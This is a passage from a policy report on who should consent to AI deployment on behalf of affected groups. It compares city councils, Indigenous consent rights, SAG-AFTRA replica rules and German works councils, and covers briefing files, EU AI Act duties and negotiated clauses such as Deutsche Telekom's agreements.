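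San Diego's experience shows that such a law can be fragile and that an elected body has powers an advisory one lacks. The council first backed an ordinance unanimously in November 2020, as Cities Today's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* reported. The city was still negotiating the text with its employees' unions in January 2022, so city staff had influence over whether the public would get a say. Eighteen months after the law passed, the council voted 6–2 to loosen it. The city had found that the law covered more than 300 technologies, including key cards for its own buildings, according to Axios (2024).

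But councils can change their minds. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out in October 2026 against the city's contract with Flock, a maker of licence-plate cameras, giving the contract's opponents a majority. The council scrapped the cameras on 16 November. In September, the council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, kept Flock cameras switched off, but only temporarily. One councillor told Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, that he wanted regulation, not a permanent ban.

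A city council answers to all its voters, which is also the weakness of having it consent for residents. If most residents want more cameras but the cameras mainly watch a few districts, the council can represent the city faithfully and still override the people in those districts, who have the most to lose.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples' claim to consent does not depend on winning a majority of the wider electorate. The standard is free, prior and informed consent, which means the people concerned must decide without pressure, before the authorities approve a project, and understanding what it involves. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) rules out relocating a people without such consent. Its wording is softer for mines, dams and other projects on a people's land, where states must consult them through their own representative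 institutions "in order to obtain" consent.

Governments and courts disagree about whether a project can go ahead if the affected group refuses consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) that a large project with a major impact on a people's territory needs their consent. Canada's Supreme Court said in *Haida Nation* (2004) that the duty to consult gives Indigenous groups no veto while their land claims are unproven. Peru's 2011 consultation law leaves the final decision to the state if the two sides disagree, which makes it consultation in the sense used here. A 1997 Philippine Act bars the authorities from licensing a mine on ancestral land until the community has consented in writing.

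Even a binding right to consent depends on who runs the process. In the Philippines, a government commission organises the meetings and certifies the result. One of the best-known disputes was over Mount Canatuan, on the island of Mindanao, where a subsidiary of a Canadian company mined gold on Subanon land. A council of elders consented to the mine, but the mountain's traditional Subanon leader opposed it. He and his supporters said that the council had no standing under Subanon custom and that the commission had helped to create it. *Mining in the Philippines* (Doyle, Wicks and Nally, 2007) describes this and other cases in which communities contested the consent that companies relied on.

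The Philippine Act defines consent by each community's own customary law, so the rule was good as written. It failed because an outside body could influence who counted as a leader. Anyone who wants approval has a reason to look for the faction most likely to give it, and a divided community will usually contain one.

Flemmer and Schilling-Vacaflor (2016), in *Unfulfilled promises of the consultation approach*, found that state-run consultations over oil and gas in Bolivia and Peru gave Indigenous communities little effective influence. Both governments earn money from extraction, so they had a financial interest in getting the communities' consent.

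Some peoples have set the procedure themselves before anyone seeks their consent. In 2014 the Wajãpi in Brazil published a protocol that sets out how the government must consult them. A protocol makes it harder for a ministry or a company to pick a convenient spokesman, though it does not make a refusal binding. Other groups, such as patients' organisations, could likewise decide who speaks for their members before a hospital brings them a particular system.

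### Performers and their digital replicas

American actors combine a collective agreement with individual consent. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates the minimum terms, and each performer decides whether to allow the use of their digital replica, a computer-made copy of their voice or likeness. Under the 2023 film and television contract, the employer owns the replica it makes of a performer but may not use it without that performer's consent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). The current contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, builds on the 2023 one.

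SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) says that performers must sign or initial their consent separately and receive a reasonably specific description of the intended use. For a television series, the producer has to name each episode in which the performer's replica will appear and describe what it will do there. If the plan changes, the producer has to ask for consent again.

The 2026 agreement closed several gaps, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out:

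- The same protections now apply if the producer builds a replica from ordinary footage, without scanning anyone.
- Producers may still make small digital changes without asking, as long as they stay within the script, but only a script that the performer had received by the time of filming counts.
- For films and series that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs consent to use a replica for dubbing into another language. The 2023 contract did not require it.
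- A producer may not use a replica during a strike if the performer could have refused to work and the use needs consent.

The ban on replicas during strikes protects the union's bargaining power, because a strike achieves little if the studios can carry on with copies of the strikers. Advertising has a separate three-year contract, concluded in 2025. It requires 48 hours' notice before a producer creates or uses a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025). ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) reports that the producer also needs further written consent to change the performer's body or voice or to show the performer nude, unless the original agreement already allowed it.

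As written, this is the most exact consent right of the three, and a refusal is binding. But a performer who refuses can lose the job. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin says that a producer may decline to hire a performer who will not agree to a replica. The union argues that studios also made scans a condition of employment before the contract, and that performers now at least learn of the demand in advance. That is an improvement, but a background actor who needs the day's pay probably can't turn down a scan, while a star can refuse and keep the part. The 2026 terms require the producer to have an "articulable business reason" for a scan, but the producer does not have to volunteer it, and none of the changes that the agents' association lists prevents the producer from hiring someone else.

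Individual consent also does not protect actors from being replaced by a "Synthetic", the contract's term for an AI-generated character that passes for a human performer but copies no identifiable one. Somebody loses a part, but no actor can refuse permission because the producer has used no actor's likeness. Producers must notify the union and bargain with it, but the union cannot veto a Synthetic. Producers have also declared that they do not intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

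The right is weaker still when a studio sells recordings of performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI model. The studio only has to consult the union, by notifying it and, if asked, meeting to discuss the deal and any payment. Individual performers have the least control over this use, since a trained model may draw on thousands of performances at once.

### Choosing who speaks

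Someone designing a consent requirement for AI deployment can choose among four kinds of representative for an affected group. The best choice depends mostly on how easy it is to tell who belongs to the group.

Elections suit groups with a list of members, such as a company's employees or an insurer's policyholders. Nobody has a list of the people who will walk past a camera. Elections also depend on members caring enough to vote. Screen Daily reported that 91.4 percent of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2026 contract, but *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* put turnout at 19.3 percent. About 18 percent of eligible members voted for terms that bind them all. Since so few actors voted on their own livelihoods, turnout is unlikely to be higher among policyholders voting on claims software.

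An existing association can start work at once and may have specialists on its staff. In Seattle, the working group relied heavily on one member from the American Civil Liberties Union, and another member told Southerland that without such expertise the process would be little more than a rubber stamp. But an association answers to its members and donors, who may differ from the people affected. The dispute at Mount Canatuan also shows the risk in how representatives are selected. A company that can choose which consumer group to ask will ask the friendliest one, so the affected group, or somebody who gains nothing from approval, should make the choice.

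Random selection avoids that problem, because nobody can pick the members. It has worked even for divisive questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, made up of a chair and 99 randomly chosen citizens, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The assembly could only recommend, however, and voters made the decision in a referendum. Randomly chosen members have no mandate from anyone and need time to learn the subject. Small panels can also miss small groups. If 5 percent of a hospital's patients speak little English, a panel of twelve patients drawn at random has a 54 percent chance of including none of them. Reserving seats for such groups solves this if the designer knows in advance which groups matter.

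When the affected group is the general public, a public authority is often the only body that could consent on its behalf. Choosing such a body is even harder when the decision is whether to release a general-purpose model. A public authority can weigh preventing burglaries against protecting privacy, which is outside a privacy commission's role. The authority should not be the body that buys the system or profits from it. US city councils, which also fund the police, partly fail this test, and so do governments that hold consultations on oil projects from which they earn revenue.

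These options can be combined. For the insurer's claims software, the works council could speak for the staff, and a panel drawn from the list of policyholders could speak for the customers. The designer then has to decide whether the two vote together or each can refuse consent on its own.

A joint vote lets the larger side win. If employees hold most of the seats, customers still cannot block a deployment on their own. Separate vetoes protect both groups, but each additional veto makes approval less likely. If five groups each approve 90 percent of proposals and decide independently, only 59 percent of proposals win approval from all five. In practice the figure would be higher, because groups tend to object to the same bad proposals. But each group could also withhold consent to win an unrelated concession.

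Under German law, the representatives of trainees or of severely disabled employees can have a works council decision suspended for a week if they believe it seriously harms the people they represent. During that week, the two sides look for a solution. The majority still decides in the end, but it has to hear the objection first. This compromise causes little delay, though it also gives little protection against a majority that has already made up its mind.

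A stronger version would give each group a veto over only the effects on its own members. The insurer's staff could refuse the logging of their work but not the error rate, and the customers' panel could refuse the error rate but not the staffing plan. The groups would argue over the boundaries, as happens under section 87, but none could hold up the whole system over an issue that mainly concerns another group.

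Individual consent still makes sense where a system can exclude one person without affecting the others. An actor can refuse a replica while the rest of the cast accept theirs, although the actor may lose the job. The insurer could likewise let any customer ask for a human decision at no extra charge. But policyholders cannot opt out of the software's effect on premiums, and pedestrians cannot opt out of a camera, so the choice of representative matters most for effects like these.

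## Giving the consenting body enough information

A works council that doesn't know what an AI assistant records is only approving the employer's description of it. If that description leaves out a log of how quickly each person answers messages, the agreement still binds the whole workforce, and the employer can point to it when somebody complains, even though the council never considered the log. Employees may even be worse off than with no agreement, because they assume their representatives have checked the system.

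### Documents, early notice and experts

A German council's earliest right to information is under section 90, which covers plans to use AI. The employer must hand over the necessary documents and discuss the effects on employees while the council's objections can still change the plan. According to Covington, the employer must inform the council at the planning stage, before finalising its decisions. Ideally it does so before signing a contract, since a vendor answers awkward questions more readily while it still hopes to make a sale.

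Section 80(2) gives the council a broader right that lasts throughout the project. The employer must supply comprehensive information, and the council can ask at any time for documents it needs for its work. Where necessary, the employer must also make knowledgeable employees available, taking account of the council's suggestions. For example, an administrator who can open the assistant's settings may be more useful to the council than brochures.

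The council may also call in outside experts at the employer's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, and the employer can dispute this. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. In the bill it sent to the Bundesrat that year, the government justified the AI rules partly by arguing that involving councils early builds employees' trust in the technology.

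The change did not end all disputes about experts. The council must still agree with the employer on details such as the person and the fee, and the Act sets no qualifications for the job. An employer can also argue that a scheduler following fixed rules is not AI. If that argument succeeds, the council must show that it needs an expert. The two sides can avoid repeating these arguments by agreeing on a permanent expert.

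A council can enforce its information rights in the labour courts, but its right to withhold consent is probably more effective. An employer that only has to consult the council may be content for it to know little, but one that needs its consent has a reason to answer questions, since the council can withhold consent until it receives the documents. If a consent rule sets a deadline, the period should therefore begin only once the representatives have a complete file.

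Covington warns that the governing coalition's plans to speed up the introduction of AI could change some of these rights. The draft labour law reform that became public in November 2026 doesn't appear to change them. The co-determination change described in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren* (2026) concerns seats on company boards.

### Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act

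The AI Act will add a much more limited duty. Under article 26(7), which Springlex (2024) reproduces, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers "that they will be subject to the use" of a high-risk AI system before using it at the workplace. The requirement does not mention documents, error rates or effects on jobs, so a short notice that a high-risk system will help assign shifts from Monday might satisfy it. An annotated model agreement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes both German law and the AI Act as relying on early information, but article 26(7) only requires the information to come before use.

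The duty does not apply yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these include AI used in employment. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an older recruitment tool for years without having to give anyone this notice. Freshfields points out that the AI Act contains no such duty for systems below the high-risk category.

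The BDA, Germany's national employers' confederation, wants to abolish the duty in article 26(7) before it takes effect. Its position paper *AI at work* (2026) calls the article redundant because EU and national law already require employers to inform their staff. This is largely true of German workplaces with a works council, where section 90 requires more information at an earlier stage. The objection is weaker for workplaces without representatives, because although German employers must already explain to each employee how planned technology will affect their job, workers elsewhere in the EU may have no comparable right.

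### What belongs in the briefing file

None of these rules lists what representatives should receive about an AI system. The German Act refers to "comprehensive information" and "necessary documents", which leaves the council to work out what to ask. A consent requirement can do better by prescribing a briefing file. The table shows one possible version. In it, "developer" includes both the firm that sells the finished product and the maker of the underlying model, since the deployer depends on both.

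| Item | What representatives need to know | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The tasks the system is for, and the uses the employer rules out | Deployer |
| Data taken in | Which messages, files and staff records the system can read | Deployer; only the developer knows the training data |
| Logs kept | What the system records about each user, and for how long | Deployer for logs it can open; only the developer for those on its own servers |
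| Who sees the logs | Names of the roles with access, inside and outside the company | Deployer for its own staff; only the developer for its employees and subcontractors |
| Decisions affected | Which decisions about staff or customers the output may influence | Deployer |
| Known error rates | How often it fails, at which tasks and for which groups | Developer for its own tests; deployer for a trial on its own work |
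| Model supplier and version | Whose model the product runs on, and which release | Often only the developer |
| Changes the supplier may make alone | What can change without the deployer's agreement | Deployer, from the contract; only the developer knows what it plans |
| Planned effects on jobs | Posts cut or left vacant, new tasks, retraining | Deployer |

It is suspicious if the file omits the system's purpose, the decisions it affects or its effects on jobs, because the employer could supply this information without anyone's help. If the model version is missing, the employer may not know it. For every gap, the file should therefore state whom the employer asked and what answer it got.

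When the body receives information also matters. Brenscheidt advises employers to give councils a technical briefing before negotiating about a particular system, and writes that companies which do this report shorter negotiations and narrower disputes. The toolkit gives no figures, but the advice makes sense, since a council that has had time to read the documentation has less reason to object that the system is opaque. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* would involve representatives even earlier. Besides checklists, it proposes a moderated dialogue about the system's specification, which would let employees influence what the company orders.

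### The file for a bought-in assistant

Suppose a housing company with 400 employees wants an AI assistant to summarise tenants' emails and draft replies. It buys the assistant from a software firm, which runs it on another company's general-purpose model.

The housing company can fill in much of the file in a day or two. The assistant's purpose is to help answer tenants faster, and the company rules out using it to appraise staff. It will read the shared mailbox and the tenants' records. An administrator finds in the settings a log of each user's name, the time of every request and the number of drafts. Two administrators can see the log, and the company can delete entries after 30 days. The company expects to leave three posts vacant and dismiss nobody.

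Listing the decisions affected takes more thought. The company's first draft lists none because employees will still decide which repairs are urgent, but they will now do so after reading a summary. If the summary leaves out that water is dripping near a fuse box, the repair may wait until next week. A caseworker on the council would probably notice this risk sooner than the IT department.

The vendor's brochure gives a single accuracy figure, from a test on business emails in English. The company therefore tries the assistant on 200 old emails from its own tenants, and staff find nine summaries that omit something important. That is 4.5 percent, though with such a small sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. It is still a better guide than the brochure's figure, because it comes from the kind of emails the assistant will summarize.

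The rest of the file stays blank. The vendor names the company that makes the model but not the version, because it sends each request to whichever version is cheapest at the time. It keeps copies of requests on its own servers for "a limited period" and won't say which subcontractors can read them. Under the contract, the vendor can replace the model without notice, so the result of the trial may be out of date within a month. The vendor may not even know the model's typical faults, because it bought access to the model much as the housing company bought the assistant.

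The works council cannot demand the missing answers from the vendor, because the German Act binds only the employer. The housing company could make the answers a condition of the purchase, but a customer with 400 employees has little bargaining power over a large software firm. A larger customer, such as a ministry or a car manufacturer, might get them. The council can still take the gaps into account, for example by agreeing to the assistant for routine letters but not for repair requests.

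The AI Act offers some help in getting information from developers, but mostly in cases unlike this one. From December 2027, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using an assistant to rate its employees, will count as the system's new provider. The original provider must then tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and supply technical documentation and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and the maker of a general assistant has a strong reason to put that in its terms. The EU's AI Office may order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and provide access to them, but it may use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a works council is unlikely to receive that information.

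### What managers understand

Even an honest employer may not be able to explain the software it uses. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Managers who use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers were asked about problems they had observed in their own workplaces. 27 percent reported being unable to follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, yet 60 percent thought the tools had improved their own decisions.

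More than 27 percent of managers probably could not explain their software, because managers who never try to trace a recommendation have no difficulty to report. The survey also covers simple tools such as shift planners and time recorders, which may not use AI. Its results first appeared in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), so they are of little use for judging the general-purpose assistants that companies are now introducing, whose output is usually harder to trace than a shift plan.

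Almost two-thirds of the managers said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about such tools. The OECD adds that researchers still need to find out how well these measures work. If the manager leading a consultation doesn't understand the software, the people taking part could easily learn little from it.

### Secrets, costs and undiscovered faults

A German employer can usually show its works council documents that contain trade secrets. Council members and their experts must keep any business secret that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, even after their work for the council ends. But the vendor's contract may forbid the company to pass documents on, which is another reason to involve the council before the contract is signed.

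Secrecy can also lead councils to duplicate each other's work. Council members may discuss a secret with the group's other councils and with employee representatives on the supervisory board, but not with a council at another company. If fifty companies buy the same assistant, fifty councils may each pay an expert to find the same hidden log.

That can become expensive. When parliament debated the 2021 change, BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, said that negotiating over such software took immense effort and warned that automatic access to AI experts could increase it considerably. It complained that the negotiations often produced only an agreement that nobody would use data on performance. If an expert charged €1,500 a day and needed four days for each system, a company introducing 20 systems a year would pay €120,000. A large manufacturer could afford this, but the housing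 company might buy less software or tell its council less about it.

Training is cheaper, and KI-Campus offers employee representatives a free online course, *KI & Mitbestimmung*, that covers how AI works and what rights they have, and lets them draft a works agreement. A course can prepare a council to ask for the logs, but it can't cover what the council's particular vendor stores. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Böckler Foundation, argues for sharing the burden more widely. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) writes that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that in the medium term they will need standards that apply beyond a single company. A public body could, for example, test a widely used assistant once and publish the result for every council.

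Experts and public bodies cannot pass on information that nobody has discovered. The developer of a general-purpose model tests it before release, but the developer has never seen the housing company's emails, and people will use the model for tasks that the developer did not think to test. Suppose none of the drafts in the 200-email trial promised a tenant something the company had never offered. By a common statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or 600 false promises a year at 40,000 emails. A longer trial would help, as would a duty to report faults to the council after the launch, but another document from the vendor would not.

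The council also depends on the employer for almost everything in the file, including the choice of emails for the trial. It can reduce this dependence by picking the emails itself, questioning the administrator directly, or having its expert use a test account. Even so, it will struggle to find a report that the employer hasn't mentioned and the vendor hasn't documented.

### Whether representatives need to understand the model

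An employer might reply that representatives don't need most of this technical information, because they have to judge what a system does to people's work. A nurse, for example, can tell that a rota is unfair without knowing how the software produced it.

An OECD experiment gives this reply some support. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) had workers at three German manufacturing firms try a simulated management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. By comparing and discussing the effects of different settings, managers, workers and works council members were able to agree on a design that they thought would improve the jobs while preserving the productivity gains. But three firms are a small sample, as Milanez acknowledges in calling for larger studies, and the simulation let participants experience the effects before they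 had to decide.

The reply works best where employees can quickly see the effects, as with a shift plan or a target for calls per hour. In such cases, a body like the housing company's council loses little by not having the model's internal calculations, because even specialists would struggle to predict from them how an assistant will summarise a complaint about a broken boiler.

Council members' own experience of a tool is less useful for judging effects that no single employee can see. If a rating tool marks down people who work part-time, each of them sees only a disappointing score. The council needs the average scores of part-time and full-time staff to discover the pattern, and a list of the data behind the scores to find out why it occurs. It still doesn't need the model's internals.

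Judging a system by its effects also fails when it can do something it isn't doing yet. For example, an employer may trial an assistant with its feature for rating the tone of employees' messages switched off. Nobody would notice any effect, but an administrator could turn the feature on in a minute. German law bases the consent requirement on what a device is suitable for, so the briefing file should also list switched-off features and who can activate them.

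## Negotiating conditions, and the harms they catch

A works council that discovers a switched-off feature for rating the tone of messages seldom rejects the whole assistant. It is more likely to ask for a written promise that the feature will stay off and a way to check. In the German cases that researchers have followed closely, councils rarely refuse a system outright and usually accept it with conditions.

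Deutsche Telekom has the best-known agreements. Its group works council can veto an AI system, but *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) reports that members had rarely needed to, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. Even an open dispute can end in a changed system. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute at Amazon Alexa that went to an arbitration board. The agreement that followed in 2020 lets the company keep its software but bars it from using the software's performance data to promote or dismiss anyone.

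No one knows how rare refusals are across Germany, because employers don't have to report them to any authority. The closest available count comes from the Californian surveillance ordinances, with roughly one permanent rejection in 190. A low rate in Germany could mean, as in California, that managers drop their worst ideas beforehand or that the council signs whatever it is given. The content of the agreements is a better guide to which is happening.

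### The standard clauses

Special agreements on AI are still new, although the survey in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* found 31 companies with one in 2025, up from four a year earlier. Other companies extend their existing arrangements to cover AI. *Etablierte Strukturen nutzen, um Bots und KI zu regeln* (Grasy and Seibold, 2023) describes how Heidelberg Materials, a maker of building materials, regulates its software bots and AI through its established IT procedures. Both approaches tend to produce much the same clauses. The examples in the table come from Doellgast and colleagues, who cover agreements with trade unions as well as works councils.

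| Clause | Harm it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No individual performance scoring | Surveillance and constant pressure | Deutsche Telekom: figures only for groups of at least five |
| Limits on logs and access | Later misuse of data collected for another purpose | Boliden (Sweden): location data under anonymous numbers |
| Human decision in personnel matters | Unfair decisions that nobody can explain | Spanish banks: no decisions "based solely and exclusively on automated variables" |
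| Banned uses | Intrusions that no safeguard makes acceptable | Deutsche Telekom: no analysis of employees' emotions |
| Training | Deskilling, and representatives who can't follow the technology | Parcelforce (UK): union representatives get the same training as depot managers |
| Job guarantees | Dismissals | A German logistics company: no use of new tools to cut jobs |
| Review dates | Harms that appear only in use | Royal Mail (UK): trials of at most 90 days, with agreed success criteria |

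The ban on individual scoring is older than workplace AI. IBM Germany's earlier agreements prohibited using IT system data for "behavior and performance reviews" of individuals. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2020) analysed how about 30 IT agreements regulate the evaluation of data. Telekom's version of the ban lets employees see their own figures and decide whether to show them to a team leader, who is not allowed to ask for them.

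A manager who can choose the groups can work out one person's figures from group averages. For example, if six people averaged 50 calls yesterday and five of them averaged 52, the sixth took 40. An agreement therefore has to fix who belongs to each group as well as the minimum group size.

Limits on logs and access cover data that an employer has good reason to collect but could later misuse. Boliden, a mining company, needs to know where its miners are in case it has to rescue them. Its system tracks numbers instead of names, and a number can be linked to a name only in an emergency and with a union representative's password. Telekom's rules cover more ordinary software. Managers can see only the parts of an employee's calendar that matter for a project, and nobody may record team meetings or measure working time through the videoconferencing tool.

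This kind of clause works less well for general-purpose assistants. Grasy lists the established tools in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an IG Metall guide for works councils: catalogues of permitted data, rules on who has which access rights, limits on connections between systems, and a general ban on whatever the agreement does not expressly allow. Grasy considers them necessary but often no longer sufficient for AI. This is probably because conventional software produces predesigned reports, which a council can read and approve one by one, while an assistant writes a new report whenever a manager asks for one. The council then has to restrict what the assistant can read or what managers may ask it.

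The requirement that a human make the decision is easy to meet without much scrutiny, since a personnel manager who approves forty rankings in ten minutes has technically decided forty cases. Telekom's agreement adds a more useful protection by letting employees affected by a machine's conclusion ask the people responsible for the system to review that conclusion. Under IBM's 2020 agreement, an ethics council of AI experts and representatives of both sides also examines the software's recommendations and corrects them if necessary.

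Banning a use works like refusing consent to one function. Telekom may not use AI to analyse emotions, to ascribe personality traits to employees or to gather information about their union membership, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban on emotion analysis dates from 2022, before the EU's AI Act largely prohibited emotion recognition at work. IBM's agreement sorts uses by risk. It prohibits automated personnel decisions without human oversight and allows training recommendations that only the employee and the direct supervisor can see. Career planning falls in between and needs further checks or negotiation.

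Training clauses range from offering a single seminar to preparing workers for a new career. Brazil's banks agreed in 2024 to finance 3,000 scholarships for women to take IT courses, because automation was shrinking the customer service jobs that many women held. Such a promise helps workers most if the employer also commits to filling its new jobs with the people it has trained.

Job guarantees address a worry that employees often raise first, that AI will put them out of work. When the union IG Metall, which employs 2,500 people, began to use AI, its central works council feared that any time saved would lead to dismissals. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, the council wanted detailed rules for every eventuality, but Agnieszka Payerl, who trained staff for the employer's side, argued that nobody knew enough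 yet to write them. The first agreement set only a rough framework, but employees no longer had to fear being monitored through their use of AI or losing their jobs by handing tasks to it.

Grasy suggests stating in the preamble that cutting staff and lowering pay or skill levels are not goals of using AI. According to Grasy, a preamble doesn't regulate anything directly, although courts like to use it to interpret the other clauses. An employer that cuts fifty jobs can say the cuts were a consequence of the software, not a goal. A clause that rules out dismissals for a fixed period leaves less room for that argument, and the guide has separate sections on securing jobs and pay.

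Review clauses commit both sides to reassess the system once it is running. At Telekom, an expert group with equal numbers from each side holds regular workshops to evaluate workforce analytics, and the council can demand an unscheduled check if it suspects someone is breaking the rules. Reviews matter more when the supplier can change the underlying model.

### Deutsche Telekom's agreements since 2016

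Telekom's group works council and management have negotiated agreements on digital technology since 2016. For years the council wrote a separate agreement for each new tool, which took too long as new tools kept arriving. In March 2021 the two sides revised their agreement on IT systems, and in October 2022 they concluded what they call an AI manifesto. It contains rules as well as principles. For example, employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine, and the council must receive early information on an AI system's data sources and on the plans for checking its quality in operation and handling emergencies.

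How much scrutiny a system gets depends on a five-level scale of the harm it could do to employees.

| Level | Typical system | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential for harm | No separate rules |
| 2 | Reduces employees' freedom to decide | Transparency duties and an impact assessment |
| 3 and 4 | Sensors that detect and process employees' behaviour | Approval in advance, or a ban |
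| 5 | Could monitor performance or behaviour, with consequences for pay | No introduction without the council's consent |

Management informs the council as early as possible, and the two sides draw up a profile of the system. If the profile raises no concerns, as is usual at level 1, they close it and the general rules apply. Otherwise they renegotiate only the points on which the system departs from those rules. Even at level 5, the strictest category, the council can agree in part if an evaluation shows that the monitoring is technically impossible. In practice, so strict a classification often gives management a reason to remove a function and return to the council.

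This lets management move faster. It also gives the council more time for difficult cases and spares it from arguing each time about whether it has a say at all. Works council members told Doellgast and colleagues that the agreements had improved health and safety at work and made employees more positive about the systems. They also thought the procedure made the council less likely to oppose an expensive system after the company had paid for it.

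These are the opinions of people who negotiated the agreements. Haipeter and colleagues also relied on documents and on interviews with council members, whom they accompanied over two years. They found the new rules still in a learning phase a year after the manifesto. The Telekom case is strong evidence of what a council can get an employer to sign, but much weaker evidence that employees are better off. Showing that would require data from the employees themselves and from similar companies without such rules.

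Few works councils could copy Deutsche Telekom's approach. The company has more than 90,000 employees in Germany, nearly 80 percent of them in a union, and the German state still held almost a third of its shares in 2022. Its group works council has a special committee for IT. The company's size is also a difficulty, because the experts at the top have to explain their compromises to nearly a thousand local council members who did not negotiate them.

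### Other technology companies, and councils with less power

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), a study in the journal *Work and Occupations*, compares works council initiatives on AI tools in three German information and communications technology companies to learn what conditions workers need to gain a say in such decisions. Comparing councils that took the initiative is a sensible way to learn how workers gain influence, but it can't show how common that influence is.

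A comparison of Telekom with IBM and Siemens suggests some of these conditions. By 2020, IBM Germany had a framework agreement on AI, which set rules for a whole class of systems. Management, the council, representatives of severely disabled employees and the company's IT specialists had first attended workshops together to learn how the technology worked. According to *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022), management and the council also had similar aims, such as leaving decisions to people. The agreement may therefore have required IBM to give up little that it wanted to keep.

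Siemens also develops and uses AI, but by 2023 its central works council had not reached a basic agreement with management on it. The council had guidelines on data protection and "AI cards", profiles that describe what an application does and how it might affect jobs. Haipeter and colleagues found that the council was still reacting to systems after the company had introduced them. So a strong legal right and a large, well-informed council don't guarantee early influence.

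Agreements at other companies are weaker than Telekom's. Haipeter and colleagues review studies that found most German councils react to digital projects instead of helping to design them, especially in smaller firms, where they lack time and technical knowledge. The support project *Arbeit 2020* gave councils outside consultants and up to ten workshops each. Nearly 100 companies took part, and the project led to about 20 agreements, most of them about the council's right to be involved in later projects. If only about one in five companies reaches an agreement with that much help, Telekom's terms are closer to the upper limit than to the average.

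An agreement's coverage can also depend on how it defines AI. IBM had not fully settled when a system counts as intelligent. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German companies, found that employers may play down the AI in personnel software to avoid scrutiny by employee representatives. Terms that cover a function, such as ranking employees, are harder to avoid this way than terms that cover only what is called AI.

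### The OECD experiment

Case studies can't show whether managers gave up anything valuable when they accepted a council's terms. Milanez's laboratory experiment comes closer to answering this, because managers, workers and council members discussed a simulated management system whose design affected both productivity and job quality.

Their agreement on a design they thought served both sides matters because opponents of a consent requirement often assume that every concession to employees reduces output. If some designs are better for workers and no worse for the firm, the two sides can find them by negotiating, and an employer that never asks its workers may overlook them.

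The result depends on the participants' own judgement that both sides gained. People who have just worked out a compromise have some reason to think well of it, and a simulation can't show whether output holds up after six months or whether the job becomes tiresome. Nobody could lose their job to a simulated system either, so the participants presumably didn't have to negotiate over job losses, the hardest subject in real negotiations. The study covered only three firms, all in manufacturing, and the finding could easily differ in a call centre.

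The experiment also tested consultation. It shows that a shared solution can exist, but not that workers need a right to refuse to reach it. Managers who volunteer for an afternoon of discussion may be unusually willing to listen. The right to refuse is mainly useful with managers who are less willing, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Which harms the conditions catch

No study has counted how often works councils fail to catch each kind of harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes the influence of worker voice on the use of AI as largely unstudied. However, the agreements show fairly clearly that conditions are most common where employees bear the harm and someone on their side can foresee it.

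| Harm | Who bears it | Who can see it before launch | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Employees | The council, from the list of logs | Regularly |
| Unfair scheduling | Employees | Employees, from a trial rota | Regularly |
| Unclear responsibility | Employees who must answer for the output | The council, by asking who decides | Regularly |
| Deskilling | Employees, over years | Hardly anyone | Sometimes |
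| Work pressure | Employees | The employer, which sets the targets | Sometimes |
| Job loss | Employees | The employer, at least roughly | Sometimes |
| Errors that hurt outsiders | Customers, patients, tenants | Staff who know the cases, if they run a trial | Rarely |
| Security flaws | Anyone whose data the system can reach | Specialists | Rarely |
| Rare model misbehaviour | Anyone | Often nobody | Rarely |

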